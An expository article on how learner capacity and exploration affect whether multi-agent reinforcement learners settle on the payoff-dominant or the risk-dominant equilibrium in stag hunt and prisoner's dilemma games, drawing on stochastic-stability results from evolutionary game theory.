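# How learner capacity and exploration affect which equilibrium multi-agent reinforcement learning reaches

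## The games, the two equilibria and the meanings of capacity

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. An action's reward depends on what the other agents do, and their behaviour keeps changing too. Researchers therefore describe these systems with game theory, especially the concept of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

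Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and one of them may give every player a higher reward than another does. Two pairs of agents playing the same game can then reach different equilibria, depending on where they start, how they learn and how much they explore. Whether more capable agents find the better equilibrium depends a great deal on what "capable" means. Two small games, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, show why.

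### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's discourse on inequality. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a hunting party in which each member decides independently whether to stay with the others and hunt a stag or leave to hunt hares. Anyone can catch a hare alone, while the stag hunt is more likely to succeed the more hunters stay. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) gives a version in which two men sit side by side in a rowboat with one oar each, and a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles.

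With two hunters and some convenient numbers, one player's rewards look like this (the partner's table is the same):

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 1.5 |

If both players hunt stag, neither wants to switch, because switching alone would lower their payoff from 3 to 2. If both hunt hare, switching alone would lower it from 1.5 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and both players prefer the first.

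Suppose a player expects the partner to hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns 3p on average, and hunting hare earns 2p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 0.5p, so stag is better only when p is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 both actions earn 1.8, so the game has a third equilibrium in which both players randomise. This equilibrium is unstable because if p rises slightly above 0.6, the best reply is always to hunt stag, and if p falls slightly below, the best reply is always to hunt hare.

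In a stag hunt, a player who is sure the partner will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, so neither is tempted to betray the other. The only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the partner will do.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the advantages of the two outcomes payoff dominance and risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium, and some player more. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 3, while hunting hare together gives each 1.5. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who picks each action half the time. Against such a partner, stag earns 1.5 on average and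 hare earns 1.75, so hunting hare together is risk-dominant.

The general condition needs four letters. Let R be the reward when both players take the cooperative action and P the reward when neither does. When only one of them cooperates, S goes to the cooperator and T to the other. Mutual stag hunting is risk-dominant when

R + S > T + P, or equivalently R − T > P − S.

The left side of the second form is what a player loses by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium (here 1), and the right side is the corresponding loss at the hare equilibrium (here 1.5). Hunting stag is the better choice when the other player hunts stag with probability above (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)], which again gives 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. If the two players have different payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of their losses is larger.

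Van Damme and Carlsson lay out Harsanyi and Selten's argument for assuming a coin-flipping partner. Both players know that one of the two equilibria is the solution, but not which one. An outside observer trying to predict a player's choice doesn't know how confident the player is that the partner will hunt stag, and so treats every degree of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The player hunts stag only if that confidence is above 0.6, so the observer forecasts stag with probability 0.4. If each player shares this forecast, each expects the partner to hunt stag with probability 0.4, which is below 0.6, and both choose hare. In general, the forecast exceeds the threshold only when the threshold is below one half, which is the same condition as in the coin-flip test.

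The condition does not depend on the difference between R and P, which is what makes one equilibrium better than the other. If we add 10 to both rewards a player can get when the partner hunts stag, they become 13 and 12. Each player then gets 13 in the good equilibrium and 1.5 in the other, yet the threshold is still 0.6 and hare is still risk-dominant. An agent that compares its own two actions against the partner's current behaviour compares 13 with 12 when the partner hunts stag and 0 with 1.5 when the partner hunts hare, but never 13 with 1.5. So there is no reason to assume that individual reward-seeking by itself favours the payoff-dominant outcome.

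Harsanyi and Selten nonetheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their theory, arguing that rational players could count on each other to see the common advantage. Van Damme and Carlsson remark that Harsanyi and Selten knew how questionable this was, and offer a bet to test the intuition. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% confident that the stranger will too. Many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

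Talking may not help much. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like the running example, a player who plans to hunt hare still gains if the partner hunts stag (2 instead of 1.5). Such a player would also promise to hunt stag, so the promise carries no information. Harsanyi later dropped the comparison of payoffs between equilibria. His 1995 theory, in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, instead estimates how likely each equilibrium is from the strength of each player's incentives.

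Neither criterion is a law of behaviour, at least for people. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. People chose stag more often where it was risk-dominant. But where it was not, the share of stag choices after eight rounds still ran from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others. A graded measure did better than either yes-or-no criterion: the largest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still the best reply. Economists call this the size of stag's basin of attraction, and in the running example it is 0.4. The larger it was, the more people hunted stag. (Strictly, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at a given equilibrium, so its true shape depends on the learning process. The economists' number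 comes from the payoffs alone.)

A game can be called a stag hunt even if safety and payoff don't conflict. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives as its standard example a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. Against an opponent who plays each action half the time, both actions earn 2 on average, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Results from that game are therefore little evidence of whether learners favor payoff dominance or risk dominance.

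The different definitions of riskiness also agree only for two players. In one version of the stag hunt, choosing stag pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays x. With two players, stag is risk-dominant when x is below 0.5. Harsanyi and Selten's definition lowers that limit to about 0.38 with three players and about 0.18 with ten. Werner Güth's rival definition, which van Damme and Carlsson compare with it, keeps the limit at 0.5 for any number of players.

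### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the example of Bill, who owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and each chooses whether to keep their cap or hand it over. Each is better off keeping their cap whatever the other does, so they don't swap, even though both would prefer to.

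Leibo and colleagues place both games in one family, the social dilemmas. A two-action game belongs to it if

- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone;
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

The stag hunt involves only fear. The prisoner's dilemma also involves greed, which eliminates the good equilibrium. With Skyrms's payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game.

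A cooperation rate in a one-shot dilemma does not measure equilibrium selection, because the game has only one equilibrium. If agents cooperate 20% of the time, they may still be learning, be making random exploratory moves, or want something other than the stated rewards. The rate therefore doesn't show whether they would pick the safe or the better equilibrium in a game that had both. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers on experiments with people. In treatments that allowed no cooperative equilibrium, participants still cooperated in 34% of opening moves in their first game. By their seventh game the figure was 14%, so an experiment stopped early would have recorded a good deal of cooperation that mostly did not last.

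Repetition brings the second equilibrium back. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, and consider just two strategies. One always defects. The other, which game theorists call grim, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. With Skyrms's payoffs, the expected totals over the whole game are:

| | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
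| Play grim | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Two grim players each earn 3 a round for an average of two and a half rounds, a total of 7.5. A defector facing grim earns 4 once and then 2 a round, a total of 7. The one-round gain from defecting is now smaller than the later loss, which removes greed and makes the game a stag hunt. Cooperation is payoff-dominant. But against a partner who picks either strategy with equal probability, grim earns 5.75 and constant defection earns 6, so defection is risk-dominant. A high enough chance of further rounds would reverse that.

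This reduction leaves out much of the repeated game, which has infinitely many strategies and many more than two equilibria, and players may disagree about which equilibrium is best. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, defend the reduction on the practical grounds that risk dominance is hard to apply to the full set of strategies and that replacing grim with tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, does not change how their treatments are classified. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, likewise measure how risky a cooperative equilibrium is by pairing it with constant defection, the one equilibrium that is entirely safe. The two-strategy version is a fair first approximation of the repeated game.

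### How the agents learn

Most of the experiments use independent learners, which adjust to the rewards they receive and treat the other agents as part of the environment. If its partner changes, an independent learner detects only that the same action now yields different rewards. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality because the agents do not reason about one another's learning.

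Q-learning is the commonest method. The agent keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of how much action a is worth in situation s. After taking the action, receiving reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the best estimated value available from the new situation, minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. For example, if an agent in a stag hunt has no memory, ignores future rewards (γ = 0), values stag at 2 and has α = 0.1, a successful hunt raises its estimate to 2.1, and hunting stag alone lowers it to 1.8. The agent updates only its estimate for the action it took, so its estimate for hare can stay out of date for a long time.

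In richer environments, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Leibo and colleagues used such networks in grid games, where an agent cooperates or defects through a learned policy, a rule for acting in every situation, rather than a single action. They classed each policy as cooperative or defecting by how the agent behaved. To determine which game the agents were playing, they matched trained policies against each other and calculated R, S, T and P from the average rewards.

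Policy-gradient methods don't use a value table, or use it only as an aid. The agent adjusts its action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. If it hunts stag with probability x and its partner does so with probability p, its expected reward changes with x at the rate 2.5p − 1.5, which is positive when p is above 0.6 and negative when p is below 0.6. Two such learners that start with the same probability of hunting stag and follow the exact gradient therefore move towards stag if that probability is above 0.6 and towards hare if it is below. A Q-learner has the same threshold but can switch abruptly when its value estimate for one action overtakes its estimate for the other.

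Every method also needs exploration, since an agent that always repeats the action it currently rates best never finds out whether the alternative has improved. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it plays the worse-looking action 5% of the time, however much worse that action looks.

Boltzmann exploration accounts for the size of the gap between action values. It picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. An agent that values stag at 1.5 and hare at 1.75 picks stag 44% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 8% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Agents therefore make large mistakes less often than small ones, and this can change which equilibrium random moves favour. Game theorists use the term stochastic stability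 for what persists in the long run as random moves become vanishingly rare.

### Four things "capacity" can mean

Capacity is what a learner can represent or compute. The term covers at least four quantities, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect on which equilibrium the learners reach.

Network size is the most familiar meaning of capacity, and it should matter least in the bare stag hunt. An agent needs only two numbers to store the values of two actions, so a million extra weights add no new strategy, though they may still alter how it learns. Size can matter more where cooperation and defection are skills. If hunting together takes harder coordination than hunting alone, an agent with a small network might hunt only hares because it cannot learn anything else. But a larger network can also learn better ways to attack a rival, so whether it makes cooperation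 more or less likely depends on which skill the smaller network could not learn.

Memory of past play changes the game itself by changing which strategies an agent can use. An agent that cannot see previous moves has only two fixed rules in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperate or defect. Neither can punish defection, so the agent cannot play grim, however many rounds there are. Once it can condition on the last round, which has four possible outcomes, it has 16 fixed rules, some of which reward cooperation. The cooperative equilibrium in the repeated dilemma therefore requires memory, whereas the stag hunt has both of its equilibria without it. The store of past experience from which deep Q-learners train is a different kind of memory. Leibo and colleagues kept 100,000 transitions by default and tried a million. A bigger store changes the data behind the estimates but doesn't let an agent react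 to anything new during play.

More accurate value estimates can lead agents to a worse equilibrium. Against a partner who chooses by coin flip, hare's average advantage is only 0.25, while a single stag hunt yields either 3 or 0. An agent that tries each action ten times and compares averages will wrongly prefer stag about 30% of the time. With a hundred tries of each, the error rate falls to about 5%. If two agents both start out undecided, a pair with less accurate estimates has a fair chance of reaching the good equilibrium by mistake, while a more accurate pair correctly concludes that hare is better and stays with it. More accurate estimates of this kind improve an agent's response to its partner's current behavior but don't account for how that behavior could change.

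Anticipating a partner's learning can lead agents to the better equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that they reach it. An agent that knows its partner adapts can accept a few failed stag hunts, each of which lowers its payoff by 1.5 when the partner is sure to hunt hare, because it gains if the partner starts to hunt stag too. But the agent might also predict that the partner is too slow or too wary to follow, or, in a prisoner's dilemma, easy to exploit.

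Exploration is separate from all of these meanings of capacity. The same network, with the same memory and the same estimates, can run at ε = 0.01 or ε = 0.5. Exploration also affects both agents, because one agent's random moves create strategic uncertainty for the other. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 over training, so their agents began by acting entirely at random. With this common schedule, every learner in a two-action stag hunt would at first face a partner that chose each action half the time, as in the definition of risk dominance. The early evidence would then favour hare, however large the network was.

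In practice these quantities usually change together. A larger language model usually has a longer memory and makes better estimates, often chooses less randomly, and may have some ability to model its partner. An experiment that finds more stag hunting with a large model than with a small one does not by itself show which of these differences was responsible.

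## How rare random moves select an equilibrium in the long run

Once two learners have both settled on hunting stag, or both on hunting hare, they have no reason to switch. If they only made best replies, their starting point would permanently decide the outcome. But an agent that explores will eventually make enough random moves in a row to change what its partner does, and the pair can then move to the other equilibrium. Given enough time, they will visit both, though they may spend far longer at one.

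Two papers in *Econometrica* show which equilibrium players spend more time in. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a fixed group of players in which successful actions spread. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied strangers who consult an incomplete record of past play. In both models, when players face a coordination game with two actions, the share of time they spend at the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. In the running stag hunt example, that equilibrium is hunting hare.

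### Two models of players who make mistakes

The model of Mailath and colleagues, which economists call KMR, has a fixed number of players, N. In each period everyone plays everyone else (or, equivalently, meets a random opponent), so a player's average reward depends only on how many of the others hunt stag. Players remember only the current number of stag hunters. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives a version in which each player has some chance of revising its action in each period and, if it does, switches to the best reply to the others' current actions. With 101 players and the running example's payoffs, a stag hunter prefers hare if more than 40 of the 100 others hunt hare, and is indifferent if exactly 40 do.

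Mistakes enter after this adjustment. With a small probability ε, a player takes the other action, whatever the headcount recommends. Weidenholzer interprets these mistakes as slips, deliberate experiments or the arrival of newcomers who don't know the history. (In the original KMR model, players copy whichever action has earned more on average, which is closer to imitation than to best reply. It makes no important difference to the result here.)

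In Young's model, the game has two roles, such as buyer and seller. Each period, two new players drawn at random from a large population fill the roles. Each player looks at a random sample of s moves that people in the other role made during the last m periods, assumes the partner will behave like the sample, and chooses the best reply. With a small probability, the player chooses at random instead. The new moves then enter the record of the last m periods, and the oldest ones drop out.

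Each player's sample must omit part of the record. If both players saw the whole record, they could keep swapping actions forever, one hunting stag while the other hunts hare and then the reverse. Players who draw different samples eventually break the pattern. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) restates the result that, without mistakes, Young's process settles on a convention if samples are small enough compared with the record. A convention is an equilibrium that everyone has played for as long as the record goes back.

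Neither model requires its players to be very intelligent. The players react to past behaviour and never consider that their own moves might change what others do later. They also make mistakes that greatly reduce their payoff as often as mistakes that barely reduce it.

### Counting the mistakes

Counting the mistakes needed to move from each convention to the others shows which equilibrium is favoured. If each mistake has a probability of 0.01, an event that needs two independent mistakes has a probability of the order of 0.0001, and one that needs three is about a hundred times rarer still. The smaller the mistake rate, the more the number of mistakes needed matters compared with everything else.

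The exponent is called resistance. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) defines a transition as having resistance r if its probability stays between two constant multiples of ε^r as ε shrinks. An ordinary best reply has resistance 0 because it needs no mistake. An impossible transition has infinite resistance.

With three or more conventions, the easiest route from one to another may pass through a third, so the method has to compare whole networks of routes, called trees. A tree has one convention as its root and a single arrow from each of the others to another convention, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The tree's resistance is the sum of its arrows' resistances. A convention's stochastic potential is the lowest resistance of any tree rooted there. The conventions with the lowest stochastic potential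 are stochastically stable, meaning they keep a positive share of long-run play as the mistake rate goes to zero.

This works because, in random processes of this kind, the long-run share of time spent in each state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at that state. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities along its arrows, so when mistakes are rare, the tree with the fewest mistakes dominates the sum.

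*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) gives an example with three conventions about property in marriage: the woman owns everything, the man owns everything, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the spouse gets 1, joint owners get 3 each, and a couple that can't agree gets nothing. Here the resistance is the share of one sex that has to make a mistake before the other sex wants to change conventions.

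Suppose women own everything. If a sixth of women mistakenly propose that the man should own everything, men do equally well by proposing the same (5 × 1/6 = 1 × 5/6). It takes a quarter of women to make joint ownership equally attractive to men (3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4). Once joint ownership is established, three eighths of one sex must make mistakes to dislodge it in favor of either kind of sole ownership. The tree rooted at joint ownership that needs the fewest mistakes goes from one kind of sole ownership to the other, which takes 1/6, and from there to joint ownership, which takes 1/4, for a total of 10/24. The corresponding tree rooted at either kind of sole ownership takes 3/8 + 1/6, or 13/24. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable. It is selected because neither sex is easily drawn away from it, not because of its total payoff, since all three arrangements pay the couple 6 in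 total.

In a game with only two conventions, each tree has a single arrow, so the stochastic potential of hare is the resistance of going from stag to hare, and that of stag is the resistance of going from hare to stag. In the running example, stag stops being the better reply once 40% of the moves a player sees are hare, and hare stops being the better reply once 60% are stag. It therefore takes fewer mistakes to reach hare than to leave it, and the same is true of the risk-dominant action in any game of this kind. A risk-dominant action is the best reply to Harsanyi and Selten's imaginary coin-flipping partner, and it remains the best reply even when slightly less than half of the others take it. Mistakes by less than half of them are therefore enough to establish it, while removing it takes mistakes by more than half.

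Raising R and T by the same amount does not make stag more stable, just as it does not affect risk dominance. The process selects the better equilibrium when a failure to coordinate pays both players the same amount, because S and T then cancel out of the condition for risk dominance, leaving R > P. Young's marriage game is of this type, and he proves that in games like it the favoured conventions are always efficient, meaning that no alternative would make everyone better off. The stag hunt is different because when the players fail to coordinate, the one hunting hare earns more than the one hunting stag.

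### The stag hunt with short and long samples

Suppose everyone in Young's model has been hunting stag and each player samples nine past moves. Players in one role then hunt hare by mistake four times in quick succession. If a player in the other role draws all four mistakes, the sample is 44% hare, which is above the 40% threshold, so the player's best response is to hunt hare. If the next few players in that role draw similar samples, hare moves build up in their role's record. Players in the first role then see hare in their own samples and switch deliberately. The whole population can therefore move to hare without any mistakes beyond the first four. Moving back takes six mistakes, because five stag moves out of nine are only 56%, which is below the 60% needed for stag.

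Now let each player sample 99 moves. The thresholds are the same, but it takes 40 mistakes to tip stag into hare and 60 to tip it back. With a mistake rate of 0.05, the powers of ε give these orders of magnitude:

| Moves sampled | Mistakes from stag to hare | Mistakes from hare to stag | Long-run odds in favour of hare | Periods before leaving stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 400 to 1 | 10^5 |
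| 99 | 40 | 60 | 10^26 to 1 | 10^52 |

The mistake rate here is the probability of taking the wrong action, which for an epsilon-greedy agent with two actions is half the probability that it moves at random. The odds are 0.05^4 / 0.05^6 and 0.05^40 / 0.05^60, and the waits are 1 / 0.05^4 and 1 / 0.05^40.

These figures leave out constant factors. For the long samples the constant is very large, because 40 mistakes can fall among 99 moves in a great many ways. The chance that 99 moves contain at least 40 mistakes is about 4 in 10^26, far larger than 1 in 10^52. The real wait could therefore be many orders of magnitude shorter than the table shows and still be far too long to observe. The odds are more reliable, because nearly the same correction applies in both directions.

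*Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a set of lecture notes, simplifies Young's model so that it can be solved exactly. Players see all four moves from the last two periods, so the record has only nine possible states. The game has two equally good conventions, like driving on the left or on the right, and players choose at random once in 10,000 moves. A society that starts with one convention still has it after a million periods with probability 0.99, but after a million million periods, each convention has the same probability wherever the society began.

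The stag hunt, our running example, fits the same nine-state model. Two mistakes are enough to move the players from stag to hare, and three are needed to move them back. At a mistake rate of 0.05, the players leave stag after fewer than a hundred periods on average and leave hare after about two thousand, so the long-run odds in favour of hare are a little over 20 to 1. This preference is weak compared with those in the table, but an experiment of modest length would show it.

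Very short samples can remove the preference for one equilibrium. A player who samples a single move copies it, so one mistake can overturn either convention. With a sample of three moves, overturning either one takes two mistakes. Both equilibria are stochastically stable in these cases because they take equally many mistakes to overturn.

If greater capacity means a longer memory of the partner's behaviour, it strengthens the preference for hare in theory but also makes learners take much longer to switch from stag to hare. A lower mistake rate has the same two effects. With samples of nine, cutting the mistake rate from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the odds in favour of hare from 400 to 1 to 10,000 to 1, but it also raises the wait to leave stag from the order of 10^5 periods to 10^8. In practice, a pair of learners that have long memories and rarely make mistakes will stay at the equilibrium where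 they began.

As noted earlier, more accurate estimates can lead agents to the worse equilibrium when they start out undecided. But if the agents already hunt stag together, more accurate estimates help them keep doing so, because a few failed hunts no longer look like a change in the partner's behaviour.

### Smaller neighbourhoods and shorter waits

KMR has the same problem with large groups. Weidenholzer explains that, for a game with the running example's thresholds, the time needed to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium is on the order of 1/ε raised to the power 0.4 × (N − 1), with the exponent rounded up. With 101 players, the move again takes 40 simultaneous mistakes. Mailath and colleagues knew this and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard. Many people think its layout is inefficient, but so many people use it that independent individual experiments are very unlikely to replace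 it in any reasonable time.

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) showed that the time needed to reach the long-run equilibrium depends heavily on which players interact. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what they play. But when players interact only with a few neighbours, they can move to the risk-dominant equilibrium quickly enough for the long-run prediction to be useful.

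Put the 101 players in a circle, and let each play only with the person on either side. Everyone is hunting stag until one player hunts hare by mistake. Each of that player's neighbours now sees one stag hunter and one hare hunter. Half is above the 40% threshold, so a neighbour who gets to revise will switch to hare. Now two adjacent players are hunting hare, and each has a hare-hunting neighbour, so neither has a reason to go back. The players at the edges of the pair switch next, and hare spreads around the circle without any further mistakes. (The first player might return to stag before anyone else reacts, in which case the circle has to wait for another mistake.)

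A single mistake can move the circle from stag to hare, but not back. Each neighbour of a lone stag hunter sees a sample that is half stag, which is below the 60% threshold, and so keeps hunting hare. By the lower bound in Weidenholzer's survey, it takes at least 50 mistakes to dislodge hare, the risk-dominant action, from a circle of 101 players with two neighbours each.

More generally, if each player has k neighbours on each side, a block of k hare hunters is enough to start the spread, and the expected wait is of the order of (1/ε)^k. At a mistake rate of 0.05, the wait is roughly 20 periods with one neighbour on each side and 160,000 with four. It doesn't depend on the number of players in the circle, so making the group larger no longer protects the good equilibrium. If agents learn at all like Ellison's players, a population split into small overlapping neighbourhoods should therefore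 abandon stag sooner than one in which everyone mixes.

Intermediate stops can also shorten the wait. A later theorem of Ellison's compares how many mistakes it takes to leave an equilibrium with how many it takes to reach it from elsewhere, and it reduces the second count when the process can rest along the way. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's example of a mouse evolving into a bat. Suppose the change takes two mutations. They can happen one at a time if a mouse with a flap of skin can survive, but must happen together if it can't. The bare stag hunt has no resting place between its two equilibria, but a richer environment might have partly cooperative policies that are stable enough to act as one.

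### How well the theory fits a training run

A training run may end before the agents reach the equilibrium selected in the long run. Suppose two agents play ten million rounds and behave like Young's players with samples of nine and a mistake rate of 0.05. The powers of ε suggest that they would leave stag after roughly 10^5 rounds but need around 6 × 10^7 to leave hare, so most runs would end at hare wherever they began. With samples of 99, no run would switch. Under this theory, the starting point therefore hardly matters when memory is short but determines the outcome when memory is long.

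Running many copies of an experiment doesn't solve this problem. In the lecture notes' small model, one of the mixed starting records leads to one convention 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. With rare mistakes, the split is still 80 to 20 after a million periods, although the long-run split is 50 to 50. Someone who trained a thousand pairs from that start would measure the early dynamics precisely but could easily mistake the result for the long-run split.

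The common schedule of starting with entirely random moves and then reducing the randomness makes this worse. The early moves favour hare, and the waits are longest later, when mistakes are rare. A pair that ends up at hare under such a schedule may have settled there in the first few hundred rounds, in which case stochastic stability does not explain the outcome.

The KMR result also depends on group size. It holds for a large enough population, but not for two players. If two memoryless players each reply to the other's last action, one mistake is enough to move them from stag to hare or from hare to stag. Some other feature of the learners then has to determine which equilibrium is selected.

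Boltzmann exploration can select an equilibrium because it makes mistakes rarer when they lose more reward. Zhang and colleagues describe log-linear learning, which is Boltzmann exploration with one randomly chosen player moving at a time. Under this rule, resistance measures the reward given up rather than the number of mistakes. In the running example, the first player to leave stag gives up 1, and the first to leave hare gives up 1.5. The long-run odds in favour of hare are therefore e^(0.5/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds are about 150 to 1, and the pair needs around 44,000 moves to leave stag. Lowering the temperature strengthens the preference for hare but lengthens the wait, even for two players with no memory. At 0.05, the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1 and the wait to about a billion moves.

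Q-learners have a kind of memory, set by the learning rate α. Suppose an agent ignores future rewards. It values stag at 3 after many successful hunts, and hare at 2 because it has occasionally tried hare against a partner hunting stag. Each failed hunt multiplies the value of stag by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, four failures in a row lower that value to 1.97, and the agent switches to hare. With α = 0.01, the switch takes 41 failures in a row. These numbers are close to those for samples of 9 and 99, so lowering the learning rate has much the same effect as lengthening the sample.

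The move from hare back to stag is less like Young's model. His players learn from what their partners did, regardless of their own action, whereas a Q-learner updates only the action it took. If it hunts hare while its partner tries stag, it gets 2 instead of 1.5 and comes to value hare more. To discover that stag can yield a reward, it needs both agents to try stag in the same round, which happens on average once in 400 rounds at a mistake rate of 0.05. Between those rounds, it will usually have tried stag alone many times and received nothing. Young's count of six mistakes therefore probably understates how hard it is for two Q-learners to switch from hare to stag.

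Richer games raise a different problem because they contain more actions. Weidenholzer describes Kim and Wong's criticism that adding an action no sensible player would choose can reverse the long-run prediction. His example starts with a game like the stag hunt, in which the safe action is risk-dominant. He then adds a third action that is terrible for whoever takes it and does twice as much harm to partners who play safe as to partners who take the risk. If the harm is large enough, a single player taking this action by mistake makes the risky, better-paying action the best reply for everyone else. One mistake is then enough to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but leaving it takes more than one. The criticism is weaker for Ellison's circle, where the damage stays local and a large population remains at the risk-dominant equilibrium. But a grid world in which agents can block, injure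 or waste time could easily contain such an action, and we could not detect it from the four payoffs R, S, T and P.

Zhang and colleagues design learners to satisfy the theory's assumptions in games with many situations and a fixed number of steps. One part of their algorithm estimates the value of each action in each situation. Another part treats those values as the payoffs of a small game and applies a learning rule with known long-run behaviour. They prove that the full algorithm selects among equilibria in the same way as the rule, and some of the rules they consider select the equilibrium with the highest total reward. The guarantee still describes the limit as mistakes become vanishingly rare, so the waiting problem remains. It also has little bearing on ordinary training, where nobody has chosen the learning rule for the equilibrium it selects.

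Short-sightedness may be the assumption that fits a pair of learners worst. Young defends it by arguing that in a large society, over a long period, no individual can expect to have much effect on events. But with two agents, each is the other's entire environment. If an agent's partner hunts hare and replies to the last nine moves it has seen, the agent could wait for six of its own accidental stag hunts to fall close together, which would take millions of rounds. Or it could hunt stag six times in a row on purpose. It would give up a payoff of 9 from hunting hare, then recover that in six rounds once the partner had switched.

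## Learning rules and kinds of noise that reverse the selection

The long-run preference for hare in the stag hunt depends on the assumptions that players make mistakes equally often at both equilibria and otherwise choose the action with the higher expected reward against what others are doing. If either assumption changes, players can settle on stag in the same game, but making them better at predicting each other usually doesn't change the outcome.

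### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the mistake rate depend on what the population is doing. In their example, two stag hunters get 8 each and two hare hunters get 6 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 4. Stag is the better reply only when more than 60% of the others hunt it, so it takes mistakes by about 40% of the population to move from stag to hare and about 60% to move from hare to stag.

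Now suppose players make mistakes at rate ε when hare is the best reply, but at the lower rate ε^a when stag is. With N players, the probability of leaving stag is on the order of ε^(0.4aN), and the probability of leaving hare is on the order of ε^(0.6N). If a is above 1.5, leaving stag is less likely than leaving hare, and as ε goes to zero a large population spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

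Their much stronger general theorem covers any learning process with finitely many states. For any division of long-run time among the outcomes where the process could settle without mistakes, some set of mistake rates, all shrinking to zero, produces that division. With two outcomes, stag and hare, players who made mistakes only at hare would end up at stag for good, and players who made mistakes only at stag would end up at hare. As the ratio of the two mistake rates moves from one extreme to the other, the share of time at stag passes through every value between 0 and 1. A fixed-point argument extends this to any number of outcomes.

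The selection reverses in the limit only if the mistake rates at stag and hare shrink at different speeds. If stag hunters always made a fifth as many mistakes as hare hunters, the exponents would not change, and hare would still be selected as mistakes vanished. But at the mistake rates of a real experiment, a constant ratio can be enough to reverse the selection. In the running example with samples of nine past moves, leaving stag takes four mistakes and leaving hare takes six. If the mistake rate is 1% at stag and 5% at hare, the powers are 0.01^4, or 1.0 × 10^−8, for leaving stag and 0.05^6, or 1.6 × 10^−8, for leaving hare. The odds are then 1.6 to 1 in favour of stag, whereas a 5% rate everywhere gave 400 to 1 in favour of hare.

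It is less clear whether real learners would make fewer mistakes at stag. Bergin and Lipman point out that players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have no reason to experiment, while players at the worse equilibrium might experiment in the hope of reaching the better one. But in the running example a mistake loses 1.5 at hare and only 1 at stag, so players who take more care to avoid larger losses will make fewer mistakes at hare. Van Damme and Weibull built a model in 1998 in which avoiding mistakes takes effort that players dislike, and found lower mistake rates at the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from players considering payoff losses when they choose how careful to be, not from their dislike of effort.

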